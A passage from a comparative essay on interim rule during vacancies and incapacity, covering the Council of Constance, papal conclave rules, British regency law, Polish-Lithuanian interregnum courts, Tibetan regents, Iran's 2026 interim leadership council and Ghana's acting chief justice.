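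The electors entered the conclave on 8 November, in a merchants' hall beside the lake. According to the figures Adams takes from Fillastre, only eight cardinals supported Cardinal Oddo Colonna in the ballot of 11 November, and three of his rivals had more. But he was the only candidate with votes from every nation, including all six English deputies. When electors could switch their votes, his support rose to fifteen cardinals and two thirds of the deputies from four nations. Fillastre and another French cardinal then switched to him together, and the rest made the choice unanimous. Colonna took the name Martin V.

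The electors faced political pressure. Henry V had ordered the English at Constance to follow his ambassadors' decisions, and four of those ambassadors were among the English deputies. Even so, the rule achieved its main purpose. Almost all of western Christendom accepted the new pope (Morrissey 2009, *The Call for Unity at the Council of Constance*). Benedict did not, but he was no longer a serious threat when he died in 1423.

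### What Martin V and his successors kept

Martin owed his office to the council, but once he held it the council lost most of its leverage. The council had issued its earlier decrees in its own name, whereas after the election Martin issued new ones with the council's approval.

In March 1418 Martin V published seven reform decrees, which covered only five of the eighteen listed subjects. None dealt with how to correct or depose a pope. He declared that these decrees, together with separate agreements with the nations, satisfied the council's demands. In the agreement with the Germans, he limited the number of cardinals to 24, with an exception for nations that had none, and promised to choose them as evenly as possible from all parts of Christendom. Adams considers the agreement much less than the council had hoped for. But Stump (1994), in *The reforms of the Council of Constance, 1414-1418*,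 argues that the reforms achieved far more than historians usually admit.

Some of Martin's changes did limit his own interests. He gave up any claim to the income of churches and monasteries with vacant posts, so he no longer had a financial reason to leave those posts empty. He also revoked many exemptions from bishops' authority that rival popes had granted during the schism, but kept those granted after the people affected had been heard.

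Martin V followed *Frequens* at first. On 19 April 1418 he named Pavia as the site of the next council, and three days later he dissolved the council at Constance. At the last session he promised to uphold everything it had decided "in a conciliar way, in matters of faith". Tanner notes that people still dispute what this approval covered. The wording is hard to read as confirming the timetable for councils in *Frequens*, although Martin had just acted on it.

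The council at Pavia opened on time in 1423, moved to Siena because of plague and ended the next year without achieving much. Basel followed in 1431, again on schedule, but soon quarrelled with Martin's successor, Eugene IV, who moved the council to Ferrara. According to SermonIndex, it then went to Florence in 1439 and to Rome in 1443. The bishops who stayed behind in Basel elected a rival pope in 1439. Later popes abandoned the timetable, and the next general council met in 1512. The interim authority had therefore bound its successors for two councils. Each council had to arrange the next one, so a single failure to do so was enough to end the series.

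### Why a council now stops when the pope dies

In no. 34 of *Universi Dominici Gregis*, John Paul II barred councils from repeating what Constance did. If the see falls vacant during a general council or a synod of bishops, the assembly is suspended automatically as soon as it learns of the vacancy. It must break off its meetings and stop drafting decrees. It cannot publish even decrees already confirmed, and anything it does in breach of the rule is void. It can resume only when the new pope orders it to, however serious the reason for continuing. The assembly has no part in electing him, and any attempt to add electors is void.

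A council therefore cannot govern during the vacancy, choose the electors or make the candidates accept its reforms. The rule also gives a council much less reason to depose a pope. The Council of Constance created the vacancy, governed during it and decided how it would end. Under no. 34, a council that declared the see vacant would, by its own declaration, have to stop work immediately.

An ordinary vacancy delays a council's work. The twentieth-century John XXIII (the Church does not count the Pisan pope of the same name) died in June 1963, between sessions of the Second Vatican Council. A similar rule suspended the council until his successor, Paul VI, reopened it that September. But a pope who disliked a council's work could leave it suspended, and the bishops would have no lawful way to continue.

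The harm could be much greater in a disputed vacancy. If no. 34 had applied in 1415, the council would have had to stop as soon as it deposed John XXIII, with two other claimants still in place. John's cardinals would presumably have elected another pope whom the followers of Gregory and Benedict rejected. The modern rule works only if everyone agrees who the cardinals are. If rival groups of cardinals elected two popes again, the bishops could not assemble on their own authority, as *Frequens* had required them to do, because only a pope can now summon a general council.

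## Regencies in Britain and Tibet

In a regency, one person exercises an absent ruler's powers, usually with a short list of exceptions. The papal rules do nearly the opposite and reserve almost everything for the next pope.

Most regencies are for a ruler who still holds the throne but is a child, ill, captive or abroad. Tibet's regencies also covered vacancies, because the search for the next ruler began only after the last one had died. Some systems divide the interim role among several people, as Iran did with its interim leadership council of March 2026.

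Although British monarchs do not interpret the constitution as popes interpret church law, judges sat in the monarch's name and no bill could become law without royal assent. A king's death or illness therefore raised the questions of whether the courts could carry on and, if not, who could change the law.

### How English courts outlived the king

In medieval England, much of the government stopped when the king died. Judges, ministers and army officers held their commissions in his name, and these lapsed at his death. Pending lawsuits also lapsed, because the writ that began each one rested on his authority. Townsend explains in *Government dies with the sovereign no more* that plaintiffs could start again under the new king, but had to pay for a new handwritten writ.

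A smaller version of the problem arose whenever a king issued new commissions to local magistrates, which could end the cases already before them. A statute of Henry VI, reprinted in Maryland State Archives' *Alexander's British statutes in force in Maryland* (1912), let those cases continue. Parliament took longer to protect cases from the effects of a monarch's death. When Henry VIII died in 1547, every pending suit had to begin again. Parliament passed an Act that year to let private suits continue on their original writs, but criminal prosecutions and the Crown's own claims for money did not get the same protection until the *Demise of the Crown Act 1702*.

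An Act of 1695 kept all civil and military commissions in force for six months after a monarch's death, unless the lawful successor ended them sooner. Parliament passed it because it feared a seizure of the throne. Mary II had died in 1694, leaving her husband William III to rule alone, while the deposed James II waited abroad. Without the Act, if James's supporters had murdered William, every army officer would have lost his commission just when James might invade.

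In 1707 Parliament provided that it would continue for six months after a monarch's death, and required its members to meet at once if they were not already sitting. The Privy Council, the monarch's formal advisers, would also continue for six months, according to the text in Heraldica's *Regency Acts, 1706 to 1953*. If the heir was abroad, a committee of Lords Justices would run the government, as they did for about seven weeks in 1714 while George I travelled from Hanover.

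These rules let the old officials stay on for a limited time to keep order. The limit was less suitable for judges, because a new monarch could drop a judge by not renewing his commission, even though the law otherwise protected judges who behaved well. An Act passed soon after George III became king let judges stay in office from one reign to the next. The morning after Elizabeth II died in 2022, the chief justice of New South Wales confirmed that his court would sit as scheduled.

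### Courts without a king in Poland-Lithuania

The Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, whose nobles elected its kings, went on treating judges as the king's deputies. In *Каптуровые суды Великого княжества Литовского*, a study of Lithuania's interregnum courts, Kanecki (2020) compares the judges' authority to a power of attorney, which ends when the person who granted it dies. The next king revived the judges' authority at his coronation. The theory mattered little while one dynasty supplied the kings, but Sigismund II Augustus died without an heir in July 1572. Some Lithuanian courts kept working for a while, until people challenged the legality of their judgments.

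The nobles filled the gap with *sądy kapturowe*, emergency courts named after the *kaptury*, the sworn unions through which they organised themselves. *Aktywność polityczna szlachty podlaskiej podczas pierwszego bezkrólewia* (Kalinowski, 2016) describes one in the Bielsk district of Podlasie, in the east of the kingdom. The *starosta*, the king's local officer, sat with four nobles who already held local posts. The court first met on 7 January 1573, six months after the king's death. Plague had disrupted the district in the meantime. The court settled few cases that day because news of the session had arrived late and the records were hard to reach.

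The emergency courts dealt mainly with crime, taxes and the seizure of property. People usually could not appeal, because the courts were meant to restore order quickly and everyone expected them to close soon. Kanecki concludes that they sped up justice, though they also used torture and led to disputes over who should serve as judges. In the eighteenth century some had more than a hundred judges, and a reform of 1764 capped the number at fifteen. From 1632 a general court also tried crimes that nobles committed while gathering near Warsaw to elect a king.

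The system worked much less well when people disagreed about whether the throne was vacant. Henry of Valois left Poland in June 1574, four months after taking power, to claim the French throne. He was alive and said he would return. *Próba reformy sądownictwa powszechnego z czasów bezkrólewia po ucieczce króla Henryka Walezego* (Makiłła 2015) reports that provinces that considered the throne vacant set up emergency courts, while others kept the royal courts going in Henry's name. A national assembly gave him until 12 May 1575 to come back. In the meantime, the validity of a judgment could depend on which province it came from.

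Some local assemblies limited the damage by telling each *starosta* to hold court in the name of the Commonwealth rather than the king, and by stopping legal claims from expiring during the gap between kings. A widow whose neighbour had taken her field, for example, would not lose her claim just because no court was open. Enforcing judgments remained difficult, and many offenders expected to escape punishment.

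The Commonwealth's interim head was the primate, its senior archbishop. As *interrex* he announced the king's death, called the assemblies and represented the state abroad. Kaczorowski (2021), in *Primate Jan Wężyk in the Role of Interrex and Senator*, stresses that he lacked the king's full powers. The first three interregna lasted 18, 28 and 12 months. Nobles came to see them as a chance to widen their privileges or reform the state without a king to object. Wiązek (2019) adds that the nobles expected the next coronation parliament to give final confirmation to the remedies they had demanded.

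One such reform was a noble-run court system with a single appeal court. Reformers proposed it in September 1574, but the local assemblies preferred temporary provincial courts, partly because violence was spreading and a full reform would have taken months of debate. The nobles got their appeal court, the Crown Tribunal, under the next king in 1578. *Trybunał Koronny w opinii szlachty*, a study of noble opinion about the court, notes that the Tribunal, like earlier courts, regularly stopped work between a king's death and the next coronation.

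### A king who could not assent

By 1788 a king's death hardly interrupted the courts, but nobody had made rules for a king who lost his mind. George III became delirious that autumn, and his doctors disagreed about whether he would recover. Parliament could pass a bill to appoint a regent, but the bill needed royal assent, and the king was too ill to give it.

Almost everyone expected the regent to be George III's eldest son, the Prince of Wales. The prince was a friend of the opposition Whig leader, Charles James Fox, and would probably have dismissed the prime minister, William Pitt. Fox argued that the prince had the same right to take up royal power as if his father had died, and that Parliament only had to decide when. Pitt answered that the prince had no more right to it than any other subject until Parliament chose him. The Whigs usually defended Parliament against the Crown, but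 in this dispute both leaders chose the theory that suited their careers.

Pitt's plan relied on the Great Seal, which the Lord Chancellor kept and which authenticated the king's formal acts. The two Houses would first declare the king incapable and claim a duty to fill the gap. They would then have the Chancellor seal a commission, in the king's name, allowing others to open Parliament on the king's behalf. Once both Houses had passed a regency bill, a second sealed commission would give it royal assent. Commissioners opened Parliament on 3 February 1789, and the Commons passed the bill nine days later.

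Under the bill, the regent could not make new peers outside the royal family, grant most offices or pensions for life, or dispose of the king's property. The queen would look after the king and run his household. These limits helped Pitt, since the prince could not fill the House of Lords with Whigs. They also protected the king, who could dismiss a regent's ministers when he recovered but could not take back a peerage.

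Pitt's supporters argued that the plan was necessary. George was still king and the law treated his authority as intact, but he lacked a way to express his will, and the two Houses came closest to speaking for the nation. There was a rough precedent in 1689, when an assembly that no king had summoned offered the crown to William and Mary. Courts already accepted documents under the seal without asking what the king had been thinking when he approved them. Letting an heir take power by right whenever his father seemed mad would also give the heir a strong reason to judge him so.

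The Whigs replied that this was a fiction, because a seal is evidence of the king's consent and this king had not consented. The Houses would be supplying the consent that was supposed to check them, and therefore making law alone. An Act of 1661 had made it an offence even to claim that they could. If they could also decide when a king was incapable, a future Parliament might declare a king incapable when he was merely stubborn.

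The Whigs proposed instead asking the prince to take up his father's powers, then passing a bill with his assent. This made it clearer who was deciding. But nothing in the law gave the prince the power to assent either, and he would have had to agree to the limits on himself. Each plan needed one step that the law did not clearly allow. Pitt's plan seems safer because it left that step to two large assemblies debating in public rather than to the man who would gain the crown's powers. But Pitt also stood to gain from his plan, since every week of debate kept him in office.

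The king recovered in February, before the Lords had passed the bill, and it never became law. By then the separate Irish Parliament had asked the prince to become regent of Ireland without limits. If the illness had lasted a little longer, the prince might have governed Britain and Ireland with different powers in each.

George fell ill again in 1810, and Parliament used Pitt's method. Hansard records that on 5 February 1811 an official summoned the Commons to hear the royal assent to the Regency Bill, although the king had not personally given it. The prince governed as regent until his father died in 1820, and most of the special limits ended after a year. The fiction of royal assent worked because everyone who mattered accepted the seal. That acceptance also made the seal dangerous in the hands of whoever held it, much like a signing key. When James II fled in 1688, he dropped the Great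 Seal into the Thames, hoping to leave his opponents unable to govern.

### The Regency Act 1937

Parliament passed several regency laws for particular monarchs before it made permanent rules for a regency, which the papacy still lacks, in the *Regency Act 1937*. The Act's opening mentions the difficulties caused by George V's illnesses in 1928 and shortly before his death in 1936. The Act's main advantage over the plan of 1788 is that a healthy king assented to it in advance, so nobody has to invent a royal assent when a monarch falls ill.

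Five people can declare the monarch incapable: the monarch's spouse, the Lord Chancellor, the Speaker of the House of Commons, the Lord Chief Justice and the Master of the Rolls (another senior judge). At least three must agree in writing, and they must have evidence from doctors. They can also declare that the monarch is "for some definite cause not available", which presumably covers captivity.

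The original bill listed a sixth person, the next in line to the throne, who would normally become regent. The Auckland Star's *Amendment Made in New Regency Bill* (1937) reports that the Home Secretary denied there was anything suspicious about this but offered to remove the heir from the list. The change means that the person who would gain most from a regency has no part in declaring the monarch incapable. The spouse stayed on the list and may have a personal interest, but needs the agreement of at least two office-holders.

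The regent is the next person in the line of succession who is an adult, lives in the United Kingdom and meets the religious and other conditions. Parliament does not choose the regent, so there is no contest for the post. If the rightful regent is too young when the regency begins, he or she takes over on coming of age. The procedure for declaring a monarch incapable also applies to a regent, except that the regent's spouse replaces the monarch's among the five people eligible to make the declaration.

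A regent exercises all the royal functions but may not assent to a bill that would change the order of succession or alter the law protecting Scotland's Presbyterian church. The first limit stops a regent from helping to put himself or a favourite next in line, and the second preserves part of the bargain that united England and Scotland in 1707. If Parliament passed a bill making regencies harder to end, a regent could approve it, because the Act does not bar changes to itself. The cardinals, by contrast, may not change the rules for electing a pope.

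A regency for illness ends only when three of the five declare that the monarch has recovered well enough. The monarch cannot end it by claiming to be well. This rule stops a confused monarch from resuming power, but it also gives the people who began the regency control over its end, and the Act provides no appeal. The monarch's spouse, rather than the regent, becomes guardian of the monarch's person, but the regent takes this role if there is no spouse of full age.

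For a short illness or a trip abroad, the monarch can instead delegate some functions to Counsellors of State, normally the spouse and the next four eligible adults in line. They cannot grant peerages, and they can dissolve Parliament only on the monarch's express instructions. Their powers end if the monarch dies or a regency begins. Britain has had no regent since 1820, so nobody knows how well the procedure for declaring incapacity would work in a dispute.

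### Why Tibet's regents ruled for so long

The British rules depend on knowing who comes next. Tibetan Buddhists believe that each Dalai Lama is reborn, and traditionally began looking for the child after the old Dalai Lama died. From 1642 the Dalai Lamas also headed Tibet's government. After the seventh died in 1757, a senior monk governed as regent until the next one grew up, and the practice continued until 1950.

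The search alone could take several years. The regent and other senior monks consulted oracles and looked for visions in a sacred lake, then sent out search parties. Promising candidates had to pick out the late Dalai Lama's belongings from a set of similar objects. Once the monks recognised a boy, usually at two to four years old, they brought him to Lhasa and began a long religious education. He took power at about eighteen. The thirteenth Dalai Lama took power in 1895, twenty years after his predecessor died. The fourteenth took power seventeen years after his predecessor died, and did so early, at fifteen, because a Chinese army had invaded.

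The regent helped to direct the search for the next Dalai Lama and could favour one candidate over another. He also had a say in choosing the boy's tutors, and was sometimes a tutor himself. This weakened the usual safeguard of confirmation. A new pope can reject what the cardinals did during the vacancy, but a young Dalai Lama had to judge the work of people who had taught him since early childhood.

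In 1793 China's Qing dynasty, which claimed authority over Tibet, required officials to draw the name of each new Dalai Lama by lot from a golden urn, in front of the emperor's representative. A lottery makes it harder for a regent or a noble family to fix the result, unless they also control the list of names. The procedure also gave Beijing a part in the choice. Officials used the urn for the eleventh and twelfth Dalai Lamas, but the emperor waived it for the ninth and thirteenth.

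### Four early deaths

The ninth to twelfth Dalai Lamas all died young, two of them soon after taking power.

| Dalai Lama | Died | Age | Time in power | Who governed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth | 1815 | 9 | None | The same regent |
| Tenth | 1837 | 21 | None | The same regent |
| Eleventh | 1856 | 17 | 11 months | The previous regent, who returned |
| Twelfth | 1875 | 18 | 2 years | A new regent |

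Between 1804 and 1895, Dalai Lamas governed Tibet in person for only about three years. Many people have suspected that Dalai Lamas who died in this period were poisoned. Each death restarted the search for a successor and gave a regent up to two more decades in office. The regent who handed power to the eleventh Dalai Lama regained it within a year.

Historians can establish when the ninth through twelfth Dalai Lamas died and who held power afterwards, but they have no reliable proof that any of them was murdered. Traditional accounts describe illness, and infections such as smallpox killed many young people in the nineteenth century. The ninth was still about nine years from taking power when he died, so a regent had little immediate reason to kill him. The twelfth's death did not return his former regent to office, because that regent had already died. Even if one of the four was murdered,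 that would tell us little about how the other three died.

Contemporary stories are not much help. Évariste Huc, a French missionary who reached Lhasa in 1846, repeated a tale that a recent regent had murdered three Dalai Lamas, strangling one, bringing a roof down on another and poisoning the third. But only one Dalai Lama, the tenth, died while that regent was in office, from 1819 to 1844. The emperor's representative had removed the regent, so the tale also suited those behind his removal.

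The case against the regents therefore rests mainly on motive, which was real enough for later rulers to fear. A few years after taking power, the thirteenth Dalai Lama accused his former regent of trying to kill him by sorcery, and the regent died in custody.

### Reting and Taktra

The thirteenth Dalai Lama died in December 1933. The following month Tibet's leaders chose a regent by lot from a shortlist of senior monks. The winner, Reting Rinpoche, was in his early twenties and had little experience of government. He led the search for the next Dalai Lama, and his reported vision at the sacred lake helped guide it to the boy who became the fourteenth. The search's success gave him great prestige, and he used his office to enrich his monastery and his friends.

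Reting resigned early in 1941. As regent he was due to give the boy his first monastic vows, including celibacy. By most accounts he had broken that vow himself, which would have cast doubt on the ceremony. He handed the regency to Taktra Rinpoche, an elderly monk who had been his teacher. Reting's supporters later said Taktra had promised to give it back after a few years.

If there was such a promise, it was private, and nobody had the authority to enforce it. The Dalai Lama, who could have settled the matter, was five years old when Reting resigned. Taktra replaced many of Reting's allies, and when Reting came to Lhasa in 1944 hoping to return to power, Taktra kept the post. A temporary stand-in had become the ruler because the arrangement set no end date and appointed no one to settle a dispute over it.

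The quarrel turned violent in 1947. A parcel bomb meant for Taktra went off without harming him, and the government accused Reting's circle of sending it. The government also said Reting had asked China's Nationalist government for help, and soldiers arrested him in April. Monks from his college at Sera, one of the great monasteries near Lhasa, rebelled, and the army shelled them. Reting died in custody in May. Many Tibetans believed his enemies had poisoned him, but the cause of his death remains uncertain.

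Taktra stayed in office until November 1950, a month after the Chinese army had defeated Tibet's forces in the east. He and Reting had spent years struggling for power while China fought a civil war and then turned its attention to Tibet. Even a united government would probably have lost to that army, but Reting's reported appeal to China shows how a dispute over an interim post can lead one side to invite in an outside power.

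### Who may recognise the next Dalai Lama?

On 2 July 2025, a few days before his ninetieth birthday, the fourteenth Dalai Lama announced that the institution would continue after his death. He said that the Gaden Phodrang Trust, a foundation set up by his office, had the sole authority to recognise his reincarnation, in consultation with the heads of the Tibetan Buddhist traditions, and that nobody else had the right to interfere. China's foreign ministry replied the same day that the choice must involve the golden urn and receive the central government's approval.

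Beijing relies on the Qing rule of 1793 and on its own later regulations. The rule was never applied universally. Even the Qing emperors waived its lottery at times, and Tibetans chose the present Dalai Lama without it. Beijing says that the Nationalist government approved that exception, while many Tibetans deny that it had any say. The more basic question is whether an officially atheist state can decide who is the rebirth of a Buddhist teacher. There is no court or religious authority whose answer both sides would accept.

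A similar dispute has already produced two claimants to the office of Panchen Lama, the second most prominent figure in the Dalai Lama's tradition. In 1995 the Dalai Lama recognised a six-year-old boy, but the Chinese authorities took him away and used the urn to select a different child. Panchen Lamas have often helped to recognise new Dalai Lamas, so Beijing may want its own Panchen Lama to approve its choice of the next Dalai Lama.

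The Dalai Lama has named the trust in advance, which at least settles for his followers who will lead the search. He also made control of the interim less valuable by giving up his political powers in 2011, and an elected leader now heads the Tibetan administration in exile. That year he said that a Dalai Lama could name a successor while still alive. An adult chosen this way could take over immediately, without a regent, although Beijing would almost certainly reject him too.

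## Iran's interim leadership council of March 2026

Iran's constitution divides an absent Supreme Leader's powers among three officials, who need another body's approval to use some of them. Iran first used these rules in full in March 2026, during a war, after an air strike killed its Supreme Leader and many of his commanders.

The Supreme Leader is a *faqih*, a scholar of Islamic law. Iran's official faith teaches that its twelfth Imam has been hidden for more than a thousand years, and Article 5 of the constitution entrusts leadership to a just and capable jurist until the Imam returns. The constitution puts parliament, the courts and the government under the Leader's supervision, according to the official English text in the Office of the Supreme Leader's *Leadership in the Constitution of the Islamic Republic of Iran*. Gambrell (2026) writes in *Inside Iran's succession process* that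 the Leader has the final say over all matters of state.

The twelve-member Guardian Council interprets the constitution day to day and checks new laws against Islamic law. The Leader appoints its six clerics. Parliament elects the other six members, who are lawyers, from a list drawn up by the head of the judiciary, whom the Leader also appoints. When a Leader dies, Iran loses its final authority, but the Guardian Council keeps working.

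The Assembly of Experts, 88 clerics whom voters elect for eight years, chooses the Leader and can dismiss him. But the Guardian Council decides who may stand for the Assembly, so a Leader who lives long enough can shape the body that will choose his successor. In 2024 the Council barred Hassan Rouhani, a former president and relative moderate, from standing.

### What Article 111 hands over

When a Leader dies, resigns or is dismissed, Article 111 requires the Assembly to appoint a new one "within the shortest possible time", but it sets no fixed deadline like the one for starting a papal conclave. Until a new Leader is appointed, the president, the head of the judiciary and a Guardian Council jurist take over all the Leader's duties. At least two of the three must be jurists. The Expediency Council, whose members the Leader appoints and which settles deadlocks between parliament and the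 Guardian Council, picks the Guardian Council jurist. It also replaces any of the three who cannot serve, so another death would not interrupt their work.

Article 110 lists the Leader's powers. For some of them, the interim council needs the approval of three quarters of the Expediency Council's members.

| Needs the three-quarters vote | Does not need it |
|---|---|
| Setting the state's general policies (item 1) | Supervising how officials carry them out (2) |
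| Calling a referendum (3) | Supreme command of the armed forces (4) |
| Declaring war and peace, and mobilising the forces (5) | Appointing and dismissing the Guardian Council's clerics, the head of the judiciary and the head of state broadcasting (6a–c) |
| Appointing and dismissing the chief of the joint staff, the commander of the Revolutionary Guards and the top commanders of the armed forces and police (6d–f) | Settling disputes between the branches of government (7) and problems that ordinary methods cannot solve (8) |
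| Dismissing the president after a Supreme Court conviction or a vote in parliament (10) | Confirming an elected president (9) and granting pardons (11) |

The approval requirement in Article 111 makes it harder for the interim council to start a war or purge the generals, and it protects the president from removal by the council's two jurists. But it does not cover appointments to the Guardian Council. As written, the article would let an interim council replace, without outside approval, the clerics who interpret the constitution and vet candidates for the next Assembly of Experts. Article 111 does not end these appointments when the new Leader takes office, although he could dismiss the people appointed.

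The article also doesn't mention the Leader's role in amending the constitution. An interim council could claim to have inherited that role too, though an amendment would still need a large revision council and a referendum.

Asaadi (2021) called the interim arrangement a critical and often overlooked part of the constitution. Iran had never needed it for long, because in 1989 the Assembly chose Ali Khamenei the day after the first Leader, Ruhollah Khomeini, died.

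### The first day

On 28 February 2026 a US-Israeli strike killed Khamenei in his Tehran compound. The interim council formed on 1 March. Its members were President Masoud Pezeshkian, a reformist; Gholam-Hossein Mohseni-Eje'i, the hardline head of the judiciary; and Ayatollah Alireza Arafi. The Expediency Council had chosen Arafi, according to its spokesman in AL24 News' *Iran forms interim leadership council*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Pezeshkian told the country that day that the council had begun work. Mohseni-Eje'i had not appeared in public since the attacks began, and Middle East Eye's *Explained* noted that some commentators wondered whether he and Pezeshkian were alive and well.

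The Expediency Council lifted some of the limits on the interim council's powers almost at once. Its spokesman said in a statement carried by the Iranian news agency ILNA that more than three quarters of the members had voted on Sunday 1 March to let the interim council appoint and dismiss military and police commanders and declare war and peace. The aim was to avoid a gap in command. The Iraqi outlet Shafaq News reported the announcement only on Thursday 5 March, so for four days the public could not tell whether the interim council lawfully held these powers.

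Article 111 does not specify whether the Expediency Council must vote on each decision or may approve a whole class of them in advance. The Council gave advance approval, "for emergency conditions". With commanders dead and officials under attack, asking members to vote again on every appointment would have been slow and dangerous. But approving decisions in advance meant that members could not use their vote to block a particular bad one later. The statement did not mention general policies, referendums or the president's dismissal, so those presumably still needed the Expediency Council's separate approval.

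### An order to stop attacking the neighbours

The council's best-documented decision concerned Iran's missile and drone attacks on neighbouring countries. On 7 March Pezeshkian apologised for the attacks and said the council had agreed the day before to end them, according to The Star's *Iran president promises no more attacks on Gulf neighbours* (2026). Iran could still strike a country from which it had been attacked, an exception Alaa El-Din (2026) also reported.

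Sexton, Shelton and colleagues (2026) reported in *Iran's president apologizes to neighbors, defies US demands* that the attacks continued that day, with missiles and drones still flying towards Gulf Arab states. Atlas News (2026) thought it was unclear how far the statement reflected a real decision to back off. Tag (2026) wrote in *Iranian President Apologizes to Neighbors and Rejects U.S. Surrender Demand* that the episode exposed how little control the political leadership had over its own forces. Azmi (2026), of BBC Persian, read the apology as a possible sign of political repositioning inside Iran.

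Continued firing does not by itself prove that the forces disobeyed. The United States has bases across the region, so a commander could argue that the exception covered most of the likely targets. Orders also take time to reach units under bombardment. Pezeshkian's explanation of the earlier strikes is stronger evidence. According to Tag, he blamed them on a breakdown in command and called them unauthorised. If that is true, the forces had been attacking foreign countries without orders from their legal commanders.

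By law, the council held supreme command without needing any vote, and since 1 March it had also been able to dismiss commanders. But it had difficulty getting armed men to obey three civilians who had held the job for less than a week.

### Who commanded the Revolutionary Guards?

The Revolutionary Guards, who answer to the Leader, are a military force separate from the regular army, with large business interests and their own intelligence service. *After Khamenei* (Vatanka, 2026) lists the security chiefs who died in the same campaign, among them the Guards' commander, the chief of the armed forces staff and the defence minister. Vatanka argues that these men would normally have helped settle the succession by signalling which candidates the security establishment would accept.

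In August 2025 Iran created a Defence Council, a small war cabinet within the Supreme National Security Council, which coordinates defence and foreign policy. Pezeshkian also appointed Ali Larijani, a veteran politician, as the larger council's secretary. Clingendael, a Dutch research institute, interprets both moves as an attempt to keep command unified after Khamenei's departure or another Israeli strike. But Vatanka writes that Khamenei had gathered the Defence Council with him at his office when the strike came. The Defence Council's secretary was among the dead.

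Ahmad Vahidi, the Guards' deputy commander during the protests that winter, took over. The Middle East Institute says he had effectively led the Guards since the war began and was formally confirmed only in August. His profile in the Institute for the Study of War's *The Militant Republic of Iran* (2026) does not mention an appointment by the interim council. A deputy normally steps in when a commander dies, but the constitution requires a three-quarters vote to choose this commander, and there is little sign that either the vote or the council had much influence on the choice.

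### Electing a Leader under bombardment

On 3 March Israel bombed the Assembly's building in Qom during its first meeting and threatened to strike again if the clerics chose a successor. Lob (2026) reports in *Who Will Be Iran's Next Supreme Leader?* that on 5 March President Trump insisted he would choose Iran's next leader himself. Early on 9 March, after the interim council had governed for about eight days, the Assembly announced that it had unanimously elected Mojtaba Khamenei, the dead Leader's son.

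Much of what is known about the days in between comes from unnamed sources. The New York Times reported that Mojtaba won an online vote on 3 March, but that Larijani called off the announcement, arguing that members had to vote in person. By this account, the Assembly then accepted remote voting as valid in wartime, and couriers carried the ballots on 8 March. Iran International, an opposition broadcaster based abroad, instead reported that members met in person and that some had not been told about the meeting.

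The two outlets also disagree about the result, with the New York Times giving Mojtaba 59 votes and Iran International roughly 50 or more. Middle East Eye says the winner needs two thirds of all 88 members, which is 59. Under that rule, he either won with exactly enough votes or did not win, and the official claim of unanimity does not settle which. Articles 107 and 111 do not specify whether members must meet in person, so the Assembly ruled on the validity of its own election, as the cardinals did with their limit of 120 electors.

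The most serious allegation comes from the Institute for the Study of War, which cites press reports that Vahidi and three other figures from the Guards pressured members to choose Mojtaba, and in some cases threatened them and their families. The appointments that followed are better documented: in August Mojtaba confirmed Vahidi's command and put Hossein Taeb, another of the four, in charge of the Basij, the Guards' paramilitary force. He may have been rewarding them for their support, or replacing dead commanders with men he had known for decades.

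### Could an interim ruler be a candidate?

Arafi was a member of the interim council, a deputy chairman of the Assembly, and a member of the Guardian Council, which vets the Assembly's members. Media reports also named him as one of two frontrunners to become Leader. Article 111 does not forbid any of this. Britain removed the heir from the list of people who can declare a monarch incapable, but Iran has no similar rule to separate the interim rulers from the candidates.

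Arafi's seat on the council did not make him supreme leader. He had only a week to build support and had to share every decision with two colleagues. Lob describes Mojtaba as a mid-ranking cleric who had never held public office and whose father had openly opposed a hereditary succession. Mojtaba's advantage was his closeness to the Guards and the Basij. A rule barring interim rulers from becoming candidates would have excluded Arafi but not Mojtaba.

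### Did speed protect the succession?

Before the vote, delay was the obvious danger. Vatanka warned on 2 March that if the Assembly could not meet, three men would exercise enormous power with no clear end date. A quick election removed that risk and gave Israel less time to kill the electors. According to the New York Times, Larijani wanted to wait until the war was over. Waiting would have allowed a proper meeting, but nobody knew when the war would end.

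However, Iran International reported that opponents of Mojtaba had limited time to speak in the online session before the chair cut off discussion, and that eight members planned to boycott the next session because of pressure from the Guards. The New York Times reported that Guards figures pushed for the final vote in response to Pezeshkian's apology. If so, the council's attempt to restrain the armed forces helped end its own rule.

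But the choice was narrow long before the war. Lob writes that Khamenei had filled the Assembly with hardliners by having the Guardian Council disqualify hundreds of candidates, and on 6 March Lob expected a hardliner to win whatever happened. A slower vote probably would not have produced a moderate Leader, but haste may have decided which hardliner won, because a rushed vote favours the candidate whose supporters are already organised, and the Guards were better organised than anyone else.

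### A Leader who does not appear

Under Article 111, the same three-member council also assumes the Leader's duties if illness "or any other incident" temporarily prevents him from performing them. The Assembly decides whether a Leader has become incapable and must be removed, but the article does not specify who declares a temporary incapacity.

The omission soon mattered because the government confirmed that air strikes had injured Mojtaba, and he stayed out of public view after his election. In September Pezeshkian told CBS News that a team of six made decisions by consultation. *The Committee of Six and Strategic Decision Making in Iran*, published by AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, argues that collective leadership has filled the vacuum left by his absence. By November Hindustan Times' *Iran is functioning without a supreme leader* (2026) was describing six men from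 a council of generals and bureaucrats as dominant. The Institute for the Study of War gives Mojtaba a larger role, saying that his appointments brought the new commanders to power. Both views could be right if he signs decrees that others have largely settled, but outsiders cannot easily check this.

Nobody has published a full list of the six. According to AGSI, the most likely members are Pezeshkian, the foreign minister, the speaker of parliament, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, the chief of the armed forces staff, and either Mohseni-Eje'i or Vahidi. At most one of them would be a cleric, whereas Article 111 requires a majority of jurists. If somebody declared the Leader temporarily incapable, power would pass from this group to the president and two jurists, so most of the six have good reason not to raise the question of his capacity.

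## Acting chief justices and temporary judges

A supreme court can keep hearing cases after it loses its chief justice, because the other judges remain. But in many countries the chief justice decides which judges hear each case, so an acting chief justice can influence how the court interprets the constitution, including the clauses on removing a chief justice.

In Ghana, President John Mahama suspended Chief Justice Gertrude Torkornoo on 22 April 2025 and removed her on 1 September. Paul Baffoe-Bonnie, the most senior of the other Supreme Court judges, acted in her place from April and took the oath as her successor on 17 November. As acting chief justice, he presided over the court while it heard challenges to her suspension.

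### The seniority rule

Under Article 144(6) of Ghana's constitution, the most senior justice of the Supreme Court performs the chief justice's functions when the office is vacant or the holder is "for any reason unable" to perform them. Unlike the papal rules, this rule covers both impediment and vacancy. Torkornoo remained chief justice while suspended, and her office became vacant only in September. Baffoe-Bonnie served as acting chief justice through both periods without a new appointment.

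The article reserves no powers for the successor, sets no time limit, and names no one to decide whether a chief justice is unable to act. When a litigant argued that a chief justice accused of bias was "unable" to choose the judges for his case, Justice Ampiah asked who would decide that and when the chief justice would resume.

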